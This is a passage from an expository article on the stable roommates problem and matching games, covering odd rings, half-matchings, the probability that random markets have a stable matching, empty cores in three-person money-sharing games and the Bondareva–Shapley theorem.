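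Tan also proved that all stable partitions of a market contain the same odd rings, with the members in the same order. One of his examples has twelve people and the stable partition (1 2 3 4 5)(6)(7 8 9 10)(11 12). The ring of four can be split into 7–8 and 9–10, or into 8–9 and 7–10. Either split gives another stable partition, but the ring of five stays the same. The odd rings therefore depend on the preferences, not on which stable partition an algorithm finds.

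The people outside the odd rings always have a stable matching among themselves, but not every such matching fits into a stable partition of the whole market. Glitzner and Manlove describe a market of ten people, with two odd rings of three people each and four people outside them. Those four can pair off stably as 1–2, 3–4 or as 1–3, 2–4, but only the first matching fits into a stable partition. In the second, person 1 prefers person 5, a member of an odd ring, to his partner 3, and 5 prefers 1 to the person before 5 in the ring.

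*On a stable partnership problem with integer choice functions* (Karzanov, 2026) extends the criterion to a much more general problem, where people can form several partnerships and choose among them by rules more flexible than a ranked list. Its algorithm finds either a stable solution or a set of odd cycles that rules one out, and this set again depends only on the market.

### Sharing time instead of choosing

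A stable arrangement always exists if people can divide their time. In a *half-matching*, a person may split his time equally between two partners. Glitzner and Manlove use the example of friends who each want to play tennis for an hour. Two people paired in the stable partition play each other for the full hour. In an odd ring, everyone plays half an hour with the next person and half an hour with the previous one. The two trios therefore play six half-hour matches: 1–2, 2–3 and 3–1 in one, and 4–5, 5–6 and 6–4 in the other.

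Two people block a half-matching if they both want more time with each other, at the expense of someone they like less. Person 1 would rather play another half-hour with 2 than with 3, but 2 would have to give up his half-hour with 3, whom he prefers to 1. Similarly, 2 wants more time with 3, who prefers 1, and 3 wants more time with 1, who prefers 2. Two people from different trios don't block either, because each would have to give up time with someone from his own trio. So no pair blocks the half-matching. Tan's second condition guarantees this in general, because each person likes the previous person in the ring less than his other partner and so would drop him first.

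This stability applies to the whole hour, not to each match. While 1 and 2 are playing, 3 is waiting, and 2 and 3 would both rather play each other at that moment. But they already have a half-hour together, and to play another, 3 would have to give up his match with 1, whom he prefers to 2.

Tamás Fleiner showed that stable half-matchings also exist when people can have more than one full-time partner. *Unsolvability and Beyond in Many-To-Many Non-Bipartite Stable Matching* (2025) restates this result, and Biró and Fleiner extended the idea to larger coalitions. If time can't be divided, leaving out one member of each odd ring allows a matching that is stable among the people who have partners.

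### Preferences that exclude odd rings

A stable matching always exists when preferences come from a single ranking of all possible pairs, with each person preferring whichever partner puts him in the higher-ranked pair. *The Stable Roommates Problem with Globally Ranked Pairs* (Abraham, Levavi and colleagues, 2008) shows that a greedy procedure finds one. It matches the highest-ranked pair, removes those two people, and repeats with the people who remain.

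The resulting matching is stable. If two people are not matched to each other, the procedure skipped their pair because at least one of them was already in a higher-ranked pair. That person prefers the partner he has, so the two don't block the matching.

Such a ranking also rules out preference cycles. If each person in a circle prefers the next person to the previous one, then each pair of neighbours must rank above the pair before it. Around the whole circle, this would put a pair above itself. Abraham and colleagues proved a converse, that any preferences without cycles of any length can be produced by a shared ranking of pairs.

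Preference for the nearest person is a special case, because the distance from Adam to Bruno is the same as from Bruno to Adam. A college could treat new students' answers about bedtime and tidiness as coordinates and assume that everyone prefers the most similar person. Suppose four students go to bed at 10, 11, 11:30 and 1 o'clock. The greedy procedure pairs the 11 and 11:30 students, which leaves the other two with a three-hour gap. The 10 o'clock student would rather share with the 11 o'clock student, who already has a roommate with a closer bedtime. A housing officer might prefer to pair 10 with 11 and 11:30 with 1, so that no gap is more than an hour and a half, but then the 11 and 11:30 students would want to move in together.

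If a group agrees on how desirable each member is, as when roommates all rank one another by tidiness, it also has a shared ranking of pairs, in which pairs rank higher when their members' positions add up to a lower total. Shared rankings also arise in kidney exchange, where two patients swap willing but incompatible donors. If patients prefer the swaps most likely to pass the final medical tests, they share a ranking of swaps, because each swap has the same chance of success for both patients.

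*When do stable roommate matchings exist?* (2014) reviews such conditions and relates the absence of certain cycles to "symmetric utilities", meaning that the same number can represent how much Adam values Bruno and how much Bruno values Adam.

People can also disagree about distance, as long as they agree on their order along a line. John Bartholdi and Michael Trick studied this case in 1986. Everyone likes people less the further away they are in either direction, but each person decides how to compare those on the left with those on the right. A student might mind a roommate who goes to bed an hour later much more than one who goes to bed two hours earlier. *Computational Complexity of Stable Marriage and Stable Roommates and Their Variants* (2019) reports that an even number of such people always has exactly one stable matching, which can be found in time proportional to the number of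 people. That is far less than *n*², because most of the information in the lists follows from the order along the line.

This is because everyone's favourite stands right next to them. The person at the left end must favour their right-hand neighbour, and the person at the right end must favour their left-hand neighbour. So somewhere along the line, someone who favours their right-hand neighbour stands just to the left of someone who favours their left-hand neighbour. These two are each other's favourites, so every stable matching must pair them. Once they leave, the others still stand in a line with the same kind of preferences, so the argument repeats until everyone has a partner.

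### When people are indifferent

Ties make the general problem much harder. With ties, a blocking pair usually still means two people who both strictly prefer each other. Different ways of breaking the ties can produce different odd rings, so it isn't enough to break them arbitrarily and then look for odd rings.

Suppose 1, 2 and 3 like each other equally and all rank 4 last. If we break the ties in a circle, we get Gale and Shapley's unsolvable example. If we break them so that 1 and 2 are each other's favourites, the matching 1–2, 3–4 is stable. It is also stable with the ties left in, since 3 would like to have 1 or 2, but neither gains by leaving the other for 3. So an odd ring under one way of breaking the ties doesn't prove that the original market is unsolvable. Trying every way of breaking the ties quickly becomes impractical. Abraham and colleagues cite proofs that deciding whether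 a stable matching exists is NP-hard when lists contain ties, so Knuth's suspicion was right for this version of the problem.

Shared rankings still guarantee a stable matching when there are ties. The greedy procedure can take tied pairs in any order, and the same argument shows that the result is stable. The line also still guarantees a stable matching, though *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that there may then be more than one.

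Chung's condition, that there be no odd preference cycles, is broader than a shared ranking because it allows even cycles. *On the existence of stable roommate matchings* shows that the condition guarantees a stable matching even when lists contain ties. The reason is simple when no way of breaking the ties creates an odd cycle. We can then break them however we like and find a stable matching for the resulting strict lists. That matching is also stable for the original lists, because anyone who strictly preferred one person to another before the ties were broken still does afterwards.

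Chung's condition also guarantees that if randomly chosen blocking pairs keep moving in together, the group will reach a stable matching with probability one, without needing an algorithm. With an odd cycle, the group may never reach one.

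## Random groups: how often a stable matching exists

Researchers also study groups whose preferences don't follow a pattern such as a shared ranking or positions on a line. They suppose that each person ranks the others in a random order, independently of everyone else. A stable matching then exists with probability 26/27 for four people, and Mertens calculated the exact probability for all groups of up to twelve.

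| Even group | Share with a stable matching | Odd group | Share with a stable matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.3% | 3 | 75.0% |
| 6 | 93.3% | 5 | 59.0% |
| 8 | 91.0% | 7 | 47.5% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 9 | 39.0% |
| 12 | 87.6% | 11 | 32.4% |

In an odd group, a stable matching leaves one person alone. Three people have no stable matching exactly when their first choices form a circle. With random preferences, this happens with probability 1/4, so 75 percent of three-person groups have a stable matching.

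Twelve people can have about 1.6 × 10⁹¹ different sets of lists, far more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe, so Mertens couldn't check them one by one. Instead, imagine that each person gives everyone else a random score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. If Adam gives his partner 0.2, he prefers any other given person to that partner with probability 0.2. If Bruno gives his partner 0.3, Adam and Bruno are a blocking pair with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. In general, if person *i* gives their partner the score *x*ᵢ, the probability that a matching has no blocking pair is

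$$\prod_{i,j \text{ not matched}} (1 - x_i x_j).$$

Averaging this product over all possible scores gives the probability that a particular matching is stable. For four people it is 233/648, or about 36 percent. Four people can pair off in three ways, so a random four-person market has 1.08 stable matchings on average. But 11.6 percent of markets have two, so 96.3 percent (107.9 − 11.6) have at least one. The calculation quickly gets longer as the number of people grows. Pittel gave up on the six-person case "after a couple of half-hearted attempts", and Mertens's computer needed about two weeks for twelve people.

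The scores also explain why odd groups are less likely to have a stable matching. The person left over would accept anybody, as if he had a partner with the worst possible score, 1. He and Adam therefore block with probability 0.2, compared with 0.06 for Adam and Bruno. The matching is stable only if everyone else prefers their partner to him.

### Does the chance fall to zero?

In 1985, Irving tested his algorithm on random preference lists and found that the share of groups with a stable matching fell as the groups grew. His groups had at most 90 people, so he couldn't tell whether the share would level off. Gusfield and Irving conjectured in 1989 that large random groups typically have no stable matching.

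Pittel's *The "Stable Roommates" Problem with Random Preferences* (1993) proved that the average number of stable matchings in an even-sized group tends to √e, about 1.65, as the group grows. It also showed that in a group of *n* people, those in a stable matching get partners about √*n* places down their lists on average, which is roughly the hundredth choice in a group of 10,000.

An average of 1.65 doesn't settle the conjecture. Most markets might have one or two stable matchings, or a few markets might have a great many and the rest none. Pittel therefore also studied the average of the squared number, which is large when a few markets have most of the stable matchings. If *X* is the number of stable matchings, a standard inequality gives

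$$P(X \ge 1) \;\ge\; \frac{(E[X])^2}{E[X^2]} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{4e^3}{\pi n}} \;\approx\; \frac{5.06}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

So the chance of a stable matching can't fall faster than 1/√*n*, but it might not fall to zero at all.

A year later, Pittel and Irving proved the first upper limit below 100 percent, using Tan's method for adding a newcomer to a group that already has a stable partition. The newcomer proposes to the person he likes best among those who prefer him to the person before them. If that person is in a pair, the partner they leave proposes next, and so on. The chain stops in one of three ways:

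- A proposer finds nobody who wants him and stays alone.
- A proposal reaches someone in an odd ring, and the rest of the ring splits into pairs.
- A proposal reaches someone who has already proposed, which creates a new odd ring.

If a person alone counts as a ring of one, removing a member always changes the number of odd rings by exactly one. A solvable even group has no odd rings, so removing any member leaves exactly one, and a chain of proposals from that member must lead to this ring. Pittel and Irving calculated that a large random group contains √e/2, or about 0.824, of these chain-and-ring structures on average. Every solvable group has at least one, so at most about 82.4 percent of large random groups can be solvable.

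They expected the true figure to be much lower. They simulated 1,000 markets at each size, and the share with a stable matching fell from 64.4 percent for 100 people to 32.6 percent for 2,000, but they thought this was too little evidence for a conjecture about the limit.

Mertens (2005), in *Random Stable Matchings*, extended the simulations to 20,000 people and proposed the formula 2.17 × *n*^(−1/4) for the chance that a stable matching exists, describing the constant as partly a guess. Under this formula, the chance halves when the group becomes sixteen times larger. Mertens (2015), in *Stable Roommates Problem with Random Preferences*, reached 458,752 people. Complete lists for a group that size would not fit in his computers' memory, but on random lists Irving's algorithm reads only about 2√*n* entries per person, so his program generated each entry only when the algorithm needed it.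 The largest groups took 14 minutes each, and running 10,000 of them took five machines about 20 days.

The results fit the formula closely. The share of groups with a stable matching was 38.3 percent for 1,024 people, 19.6 percent for 16,384 and 9.8 percent for 262,144. The best-fitting constant was 2.22, about 3 percent above the original guess. When Mertens fitted a curve that could level off above zero, its limit was still zero within the margin of error.

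### One stable matching usually brings others

In January 2026, Chin and Michelen proved that Gusfield and Irving were right. For large enough even *n*, the probability of a stable matching is at most *n*^(−1/17), which tends to zero.

Others had tried to show that large markets almost always have an odd ring. Pittel found in 2019 that the average number of stable partitions with an odd ring grows like *n*^(1/4). But the average of its square grows like *n*^(3/4), faster than the square of the average, so a small share of markets might account for most of these partitions. Chin and Michelen went back to counting stable matchings.

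The argument rests on Pittel's average of 1.65 stable matchings per market. If every solvable market had at least 100 stable matchings, at most 1.65 percent of markets could be solvable, because otherwise the average would be higher. So to prove that solvable markets become rare as the group grows, it is enough to show that they usually have many stable matchings and that this number grows with the size of the group.

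Suppose a group of *n* people has a stable matching. Four of them, in the pairs 1–2 and 3–4, might be able to swap into 2–3 and 4–1, as the circle of four people can. Larger swaps involve six people, eight people and so on. There are about *n*ᵏ/(2*k*) possible swaps among 2*k* people, and each leads to another stable matching with probability about 2/*n*ᵏ, so the average number of successful swaps of that size is about 1/*k*.

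The probability 2/*n*ᵏ has a factor of 2 because every second person around the circle gains in a successful swap and the others lose, so there are two ways to choose the gainers. A person who gains must prefer the new partner to one who is already about √*n* places down a list of *n*, and the probability of this is about 1/√*n*. A person who loses can't drop far, because he would then probably form a blocking pair with somebody outside the swap. The probability that the new partner is only slightly worse is also about 1/√*n*. Multiplying these probabilities for all 2*k* people gives the remaining factor, 1/*n*ᵏ.

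The average number of successful swaps of all sizes is therefore about 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, up to a largest swap size that grows with the group. This sum grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. Chin and Michelen then proved that two fairly small successful swaps rarely share a member. Such swaps occur almost independently, so a market with a stable matching rarely has far fewer of them than average.

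They also proved that making one swap usually doesn't interfere with the others, so the group can make any combination of them and still have a stable matching. Ten separate swaps give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 stable matchings. Since the number of swaps grows like log *n*, the number of combinations grows like a power of *n*.

Markets with that many stable matchings must be rare, because the average is only 1.65. Markets with a few stable matchings are rare too, because one stable matching usually comes with many others. Chin and Michelen chose the swap sizes that make the combined bound strongest, which gives an exponent of about −0.0608, slightly better than −1/17.

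Solvable groups of realistic size have a modest number of stable matchings on average. In simulations by Glitzner and Manlove, solvable markets of 500 people averaged 3.6. For 262,144 people, dividing the expected number across all markets, 1.65, by Mertens's 9.8 percent chance of solvability gives about 17 per solvable market.

The exponent −1/17 gives an upper limit, which is probably not the actual rate. The table compares the simulations with Pittel's lower-bound formula and Chin and Michelen's upper-bound formula, and shows how far apart the two formulas are. Both are proved only for large enough groups, so they may not hold at these sizes.

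| People | Lower formula, 5.06/√n | Simulated share | Upper formula, n^(−1/17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 44.7% | 61.0% | 75.2% |
| 1,024 | 15.8% | 38.3% | 66.5% |
| 16,384 | 4.0% | 19.6% | 56.5% |
| 262,144 | 1.0% | 9.8% | 48.0% |

The upper-bound formula drops to 1 percent only at 10³⁴ people, while Mertens's curve reaches 1 percent at about 2.4 billion. Chin and Michelen's bound still appears to be the best known, and Mertens's *n*^(−1/4) remains a conjecture.

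### Odd groups and preferences with a pattern

Chin and Michelen's theorem covers only even groups with completely random lists. Glitzner and Manlove also simulated odd groups and several other kinds of preferences. For each kind of preference, they generated 7,000 markets at every size from 2 to 201 people and at several larger sizes up to 501, plus 3,000 markets at each of two sizes, 5,000 and 5,001.

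In a test of 7,000 markets of 201 people with random lists, none was solvable, although about half of markets near that size are when the number of people is even. In a stable matching of 201 people, partners are about 14 places down each other's lists, so each person prefers the one left over to their own partner with a probability of about 1/14. The matching is stable only if none of the 200 others has this preference, and the probability of that is less than one in a million. Any of the 201 people could be the one left over, which raises the chance that a stable matching exists to roughly one in ten thousand.

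Glitzner and Manlove fitted a much slower decline, about 2.66/*n*, to their results for odd groups. That formula gives 1.3 percent at 201 people, or about 90 solvable markets out of 7,000, so it can't be right for large groups. They list the limit for odd groups as an open problem, but it is very likely zero.

Some patterns of preferences guarantee a stable matching. If every two people give each other the same rank, everyone can have their first choice. If everyone prefers nearer people to farther ones, the greedy procedure finds a stable matching.

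Suppose instead that tastes in a group of *n* people are opposed, so that whenever Adam ranks Bruno in place *k*, Bruno ranks Adam in place *n* − *k*. Each person is then their favourite's last choice. If *n* is even, each list has a middle place, *n*/2, and people who are each other's middle choice can pair up. This matching is stable because anyone Adam prefers to his partner ranks him below their own partner. If *n* is odd, the lists have no middle place, and Glitzner and Manlove proved that the whole group forms a single odd ring, as in the familiar circle of three people, so no stable matching exists.

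In another pattern, the group consists of two equal camps, and everyone prefers all members of their own camp to all members of the other, with random rankings within each camp. Such a group is solvable only if both camps are, so the chance for 5,000 people should be the square of the chance for 2,500. The chance for 2,500 is about 31 percent by Mertens's figures, which gives 9.6 percent for 5,000. Glitzner and Manlove found 10.0 percent. The chance is much lower if each camp has an odd number of members. Two camps of five are both solvable only 35 percent of the time, while a group of ten with random lists is solvable 89 percent of the time.

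The nearest-person guarantee proved fragile. In one variant, people have positions on a plane, which could represent bedtime and tidiness, but each person decides how much each dimension matters. In another, everyone ranks the others by distance, but random changes then alter the order of each list somewhat. None of the 3,000 markets of 5,000 people was solvable in either variant. In the second variant, none of the 7,000 markets of 500 people was solvable either, although about 45 percent of markets of that size with random lists are.

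So a stable matching can be less likely when preferences are nearly orderly than when they are random, and geography helps to explain why. If people mostly like their neighbours, three neighbours are likely to be near the top of each other's lists, and a small change in their preferences can turn them into a ring, where each prefers the next person to the previous one. The more neighbourhoods there are, the more likely this is to happen somewhere.

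Mertens found the same effect in 2005 when he placed people on a grid and let them rank only those close by. Each additional person multiplied the chance of a stable matching by roughly 0.97 to 0.99, so the chance fell exponentially with the number of people, much faster than when everyone ranked everyone.

If people instead know only a few others, scattered at random through the group, the number of trios who all know each other doesn't grow with the group, so the chance of a stable matching levels off above zero. With ten acquaintances each on average, the chance stays at about two thirds, however large the group.

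### Few odd rings in a large group

A market with no stable matching can still be partly stable. Glitzner and Manlove counted the odd rings in their unsolvable markets, treating a person alone as a ring of one. They also measured the size of the largest matching stable among the people who have partners. This matching leaves out one member of each odd ring.

| Kind of preferences | Odd rings, unsolvable markets of 500 | People in those rings | People left out, all markets of 5,000 |
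|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.2 | 23 | about 2 |
| Two camps | 2.7 | 22 | about 3 |
| Distance, with personal weights | 4.4 | 13 | about 22 |
| Distance, disturbed by chance | 12.6 | 38 | about 119 |

The figures are averages. The number of people outside the odd rings is always even, so an unsolvable market with an even number of people has at least two odd rings. Most of the random markets had at most two. In theory, 99 people could form 33 rings of three, but no market tested, with up to 101 people and any kind of preferences, had more than 11 odd rings. Rings of three were the most common.

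In markets with random lists, the share of people in odd rings shrinks as the market grows. Mertens's simulations suggest that unsolvable markets have about 2.4 × √(*n*/ln *n*) people in odd rings, or about 80 out of 10,000 and 640 out of a million.

A rough count shows how odd rings can be few yet leave most large markets without a stable matching. A group of *n* people has about *n*ᵏ/*k* possible rings of *k* members. Each member must rank both neighbours near the top, and each of these two rankings has a probability of about 1/√*n*, so a particular ring occurs with a probability of about 1/*n*ᵏ. The expected number of rings of *k* members is therefore about 1/*k*, which is 1/3 for rings of three, 1/5 for rings of five, and so on. Rings much longer than √*n* hardly ever occur.

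Summing over the odd sizes up to that limit gives an average number of rings that grows like a quarter of the natural logarithm of *n*, so multiplying the size of the group by a thousand adds fewer than two rings on average. If the rings occurred independently, the chance of having none would fall like *n*^(−1/4), which is the rate Mertens found. The rings aren't quite independent, so this argument doesn't prove that rate.

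Leaving out even a couple of people can make a large group's matching unstable, though, because they would accept anyone. In a random market of 5,000, people typically rank their partners about 70th, so each matched person has about a 1 in 70 chance of preferring a given left-out person to their own partner. Roughly 70 people would therefore leave their partners for that person.

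## Three people dividing money

In the roommates markets so far, nobody could move up someone else's list by offering a better deal. They can when partners earn money together and divide it as they like. A person without a partner can then win one over by accepting a smaller share. Even so, a group of just three people can be unable to reach a stable settlement.

Suppose any two of Adam, Bruno and Carl can form a team and earn 1 unit of money, say a thousand euros. Someone working alone earns nothing, and only one team can form at a time. Adam and Bruno start by teaming up and taking half each.

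| Offer | Adam | Bruno | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and Bruno share equally | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Carl offers Adam 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Bruno offers Carl 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adam offers Bruno 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Carl offers Adam 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bruno offers Carl 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Adam offers Bruno 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both members of the new team gain at every step, yet after six offers everyone has what they had at the start. Other offers would not end the bidding either, because when two people share 1, at least one of them has 0.5 or less, so the outsider can offer that person 0.75 and keep 0.25.

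The team could try to buy the outsider off. If all three take a third, nobody has nothing, but any two of them hold 2/3 between them and could earn 1 by leaving. Vazirani (2021), in *The General Graph Matching Game*, gives a short proof that every division fails. In the core, each pair must receive at least the 1 it could earn:

$$x_A + x_B \ge 1, \qquad x_B + x_C \ge 1, \qquad x_A + x_C \ge 1.$$

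Adding these conditions counts each person's pay twice, so twice the total pay must be at least 3. The total must therefore be at least 3/2, but the team earns only 1, so the core is empty.

Unlike Gale and Shapley's roommates, the people in this game don't care whom they work with. But both examples contain a circle of an odd number of people, in which each person can always turn to a neighbour who has a reason to switch.

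### Balanced families

The same kind of addition works for any TU game. A set of coalitions, each with a weight between 0 and 1, is a *balanced family* if, for every player, the weights of the coalitions that include that player sum to one. Bludov and Musin (2025), in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, describe the weights as time. Each player has one unit of time, and a coalition with weight 1/2 operates for half of it with all its members present. The three pairs, each with weight 1/2, are a balanced family because every player belongs to two of them.

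The Russian mathematician Olga Bondareva and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, proved independently that the core is non-empty exactly when no balanced family earns more than everyone together. Writing *N* for the whole group and λ for the weights, the condition is

$$\sum_{S} \lambda_S\, v(S) \le v(N) \quad \text{for every balanced family.}$$

One half of the theorem generalizes the addition above. In a core division, every coalition *S* is paid at least *v*(*S*). If we multiply each of these inequalities by its coalition's weight and add them up, each player's pay counts exactly once, because the weights of the coalitions that include that player sum to one. The total pay is therefore *v*(*N*), so the weighted sum of the coalitions' earnings can't exceed *v*(*N*).

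Bondareva proved the other half using linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. A sponsor who wants to keep any coalition from leaving must pay the players some minimum total. By a standard theorem, this minimum equals the most that any balanced family can earn. If it is no more than *v*(*N*), the players can pay themselves enough without a sponsor.

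For Adam, Bruno and Carl, the three pairs, each with weight 1/2, earn 3/2 in total, which is more than 1. The condition can also show how far a group's earnings could fall before the core becomes empty. Mary, the senior partner, earns 135 with her juniors Peter and Paul. She could earn 90 with either of them, and the juniors could earn 25 without her. With weight 1/2 each, the pairs earn (90 + 90 + 25)/2 = 102.5, more than the firm could earn by splitting up for good. The core is non-empty as long as the firm earns at least 102.5. At exactly 102.5, the core contains only one division, which gives Mary 77.5 and each junior 12.5.

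### Which threesomes can settle

Now let the pairs earn different amounts. Adam and Carl earn *a* together, Adam and Bruno earn *b*, and Bruno and Carl earn *c*, with *a* the largest and none of them negative. The most the three can earn is *a*, since only one team can form. A pair together with the third person on his own earns at most *a*, so the three half-weighted pairs are the only family that can break the condition. It holds when

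$$\frac{a+b+c}{2} \le a, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad b + c \le a.$$

When Adam and Carl form the best team, Bruno is left out. He can offer Adam up to *b*, or Carl up to *c*, to leave and join him. To keep both, the team must pay Adam at least *b* and Carl at least *c*, which it can afford only if *a* is at least *b* + *c*.

*The Roommate Problem Is More Stable Than You Think* (Chiappori, Galichon and Salanié, 2014) gives an example in which Adam and Carl can earn 8 together, Adam and Bruno 6, and Bruno and Carl 5. Even Adam and Carl would need 6 + 5 = 11 to resist Bruno's offers, so no pair is stable. Small changes to these numbers, or adding a fourth person who earns very little with anyone, would not change this. If Adam and Carl earned 12, they could form a stable pair, with Adam taking between 6 and 7 and Carl the rest.

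### Money can break a stable pair or create one

Suppose Adam and Carl can earn 10 together, Adam and Bruno 9, and Bruno and Carl 8, and partners must split their earnings equally. Adam and Carl then get 5 each, which is more than either could get with Bruno, so their pair is stable. If partners can divide their earnings as they like, Bruno can offer Adam 6 out of their 9 and keep 3. No other division between Adam and Carl is stable either, because Adam would need at least 9 and Carl at least 8 to rule out a better offer from Bruno, and they have only 10 to divide.

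With equal shares, everyone prefers the partner with whom they earn more, so the group shares one ranking of pairs and a stable matching always exists, whatever its size. Chiappori and colleagues credit Chung with the general observation that fixed sharing rules exclude odd rings, though they find such rules an unappealing assumption. The rule also has to treat pairs consistently. Arbitrary splits that differ from pair to pair can create a ring:

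| Pair | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Adam and Bruno | Adam 20, Bruno 1 | 21 |
| Bruno and Carl | Bruno 2, Carl 1 | 3 |
| Carl and Adam | Carl 2, Adam 1 | 3 |

If these payoffs are fixed, Adam prefers Bruno, Bruno prefers Carl, and Carl prefers Adam, so every pair breaks up. When Bruno leaves Adam for Carl, Bruno gains 1 and Adam loses 20.

A side payment fixes this. If Adam pays Bruno 5, Adam has 15 and Bruno has 6. Carl can't tempt either of them, since a pair that includes him earns only 3 in total. Any payment from 2 to 17 would work, because it leaves both Adam and Bruno with at least 3. The rule for threesomes gives the same answer, since 3 + 3 is less than 21.

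When payoffs are fixed, stability depends only on how each person ranks the possible partners, so a gain of 1 can break a pair as easily as a gain of 19. With side payments, it depends only on the total each pair can earn. A ring may then disappear because one pair earns far more than the others, but two people who were each other's best option under fixed shares may face competition from an outsider willing to accept almost nothing.

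### Buyers and sellers

The game in which a pair earns 1 changes if Adam is a seller and Bruno and Carl are buyers who can't earn anything with each other. Bruno and Carl still outbid one another for Adam, but the bidding stops when Adam gets the whole 1, because the losing buyer can't turn to the other buyer. In the rule for threesomes, one of the three totals is now zero, so the sum of the two smaller ones is never more than the largest.

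Shapley and Shubik, in *The Assignment Game I*, proved that any number of buyers and sellers can settle in this way. Their main setting is a housing market in which each seller owns one house and each buyer wants one. If a seller values a house at 200,000 and a buyer values it at 205,000, a sale creates a joint profit of 5,000, and the price decides how they divide it. One of their examples has these joint profits, which we can read in thousands, with invented names for the buyers:

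| | Dora | Emil | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First house | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Second house | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Third house | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The total is largest, at 16, when Emil buys the first house, Finn the second and Dora the third. This leaves out the most profitable single sale, that of the second house to Emil.

Suppose the sellers set prices that give them profits of 4, 5.5 and 0. Dora would then gain 1 from the first house, 1.5 from the second and 2 from the third, so she buys the third. Emil does best with the first house, where he gains 4, and Finn gains only from the second, by 0.5. Each buyer picks a different house, and no buyer and seller could earn more together than they already have, so this outcome is in the core.

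Shapley and Shubik found such prices by letting buyers purchase fractions of houses. The best fractional plan never earns more than the best plan with whole houses. The linear programming theorem that Bondareva used then implies that the smallest payments that satisfy every buyer and seller add up to what the market earns, so the core is never empty.

The guarantee of a stable solution depends on having two sides, not on money. *The Stable Fixtures Problem with Payments* (Biró, Kern and colleagues, 2015) compares eight models, which differ in whether they have one group or two sides, whether they allow payments, and whether each participant can have one partner or several. A stable solution always exists in the four two-sided models but may not exist in the four with a single group.

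### A test for any single group

In a single group where people work in pairs, a larger coalition can earn only what its pairs earn, so in the Bondareva–Shapley condition we need to consider only pairs and people on their own. The weight on each pair is the share of their time the two people spend together, and a set of these weights is called a *fractional matching*. The core is non-empty exactly when the best matching earns as much as the best fractional matching (Benedek, Biró and colleagues, 2022, *The Complexity of Matching Games*). In that case, every stable outcome uses a matching with the highest total.

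Michel Balinski showed in 1965 that the best fractional matching never needs fractions other than one half, so we only have to compare full-time matchings with half-matchings, where people may have two half-time partners. Half-time partnerships form chains or loops. In a chain or an even loop, there are two ways to choose every other pair, and each gives a full-time matching. The half-time arrangement earns the average of the two, so the better one earns at least that much. In the assignment game, every loop is even because buyers and sellers alternate, so the game always passes the test. In an odd loop, choosing every other pair leaves somebody out, so the total may fall.

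A small change in what pairs earn can empty the core. Suppose there are two trios, and any two people from the same trio earn 1 while any two from different trios earn 0.9. The best matching has one pair inside each trio and one mixed pair, for a total of 2.9. If everyone instead split their time equally between the other two in their trio, the total would be 3, so the core is empty. If mixed pairs also earned 1, three pairs would earn 3, and paying everyone 0.5 would be in the core.

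Even when the core is empty, the group can guarantee every coalition a fraction of what it could earn. In a group of three with an empty core, the three pairs' payments add up to 2*a* and their earnings to *a* + *b* + *c*, so the largest fraction the group can guarantee every pair is 2*a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*). For earnings of 8, 6 and 5, that is 16/19, or 84 percent. Since *a* is the largest of the three earnings, the fraction is at least 2/3, and it equals 2/3 when all three pairs earn the same. Vazirani proved that a group of any size can guarantee 2/3. If the shortest odd loop among possible partners has five people, the group can guarantee 4/5.

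In *Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games*, Aziz and Csáji (2026) study a method that raises the smallest of these fractions as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. They give a fast algorithm for when each person can have only one partner, and prove that the calculation is NP-hard when people can have up to three.

### Two of everyone

Chiappori and colleagues noticed that a stable pairing exists if each type of person occurs an even number of times. People are of the same type if they earn the same amount as each other with any given partner. Suppose there are two Adams, two Brunos and two Carls. As before, an Adam and a Carl earn 8 together, an Adam and a Bruno earn 6, and a Bruno and a Carl earn 5. Two people of the same type earn 2 together.

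One Adam now works with a Bruno and the other with a Carl, and the remaining Bruno and Carl work together. To divide the money, we need payments that add up correctly in all three pairs:

$$x_A + x_B = 6, \qquad x_A + x_C = 8, \qquad x_B + x_C = 5.$$

Adding these gives 19 for two people of each type, so one of each type earns 9.5. Subtracting each pair's earnings from 9.5 gives the third person's share, which is 4.5 for an Adam, 1.5 for a Bruno and 3.5 for a Carl. Nobody can do better by leaving, because any two people of different types have exactly what they could earn together, and two of the same type have at least 3 but could earn only 2 together.

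The payments 4.5, 1.5 and 3.5 would also keep three people from leaving, but they add up to 9.5, and three people can form only one pair, which earns at most 8. The best fractional matching, in which each pair works half the time, earns 9.5. Doubling the people turns each half-time pair into a full-time one, so the six people earn 19, enough to cover everyone's payments. Some best fractional matching always has each pair working full time, half time or not at all, so stable payments can be covered in any group in which every type occurs an even number of times.

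The amount two people of the same type earn together can change who works with whom, but not whether a stable matching exists. If two Brunos could earn 4 instead of 2, they would work together and both Adams would work with Carls, for a total of 20 instead of 19. This matching is stable if each Adam gets 4.5, each Bruno 2 and each Carl 3.5.

If some types have an odd number of people, removing one person from each of those types is enough for stability. Suppose there are 1,001 Adams, 1,001 Brunos and 1,001 Carls. After one of each leaves, the other 3,000 people can earn 9,500 in a stable way. Paying the three who left what others of their type earn costs 9.5, a thousandth of that total.

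When people can divide money, small differences between them require at most a small subsidy. Suppose the six people are only roughly alike, so that each pair's earnings may be up to 0.1 higher or lower than before. Paying each person 0.05 more would still keep everyone from leaving. Total payments would then be at most 19.3, and the same three pairs would earn at least 18.7, so a subsidy of 0.6 would always be enough.

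In the published version, *On Human Capital and Team Stability* (2019), Chiappori and colleagues expect a medical practice with many doctors of similar specialties to be fairly stable. They expect groups with a member who is hard to replace to be less stable, such as sports teams with several stars or firms that depend on a charismatic leader. They base this on casual observation and know of no systematic evidence for it.

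### Two of everyone without money

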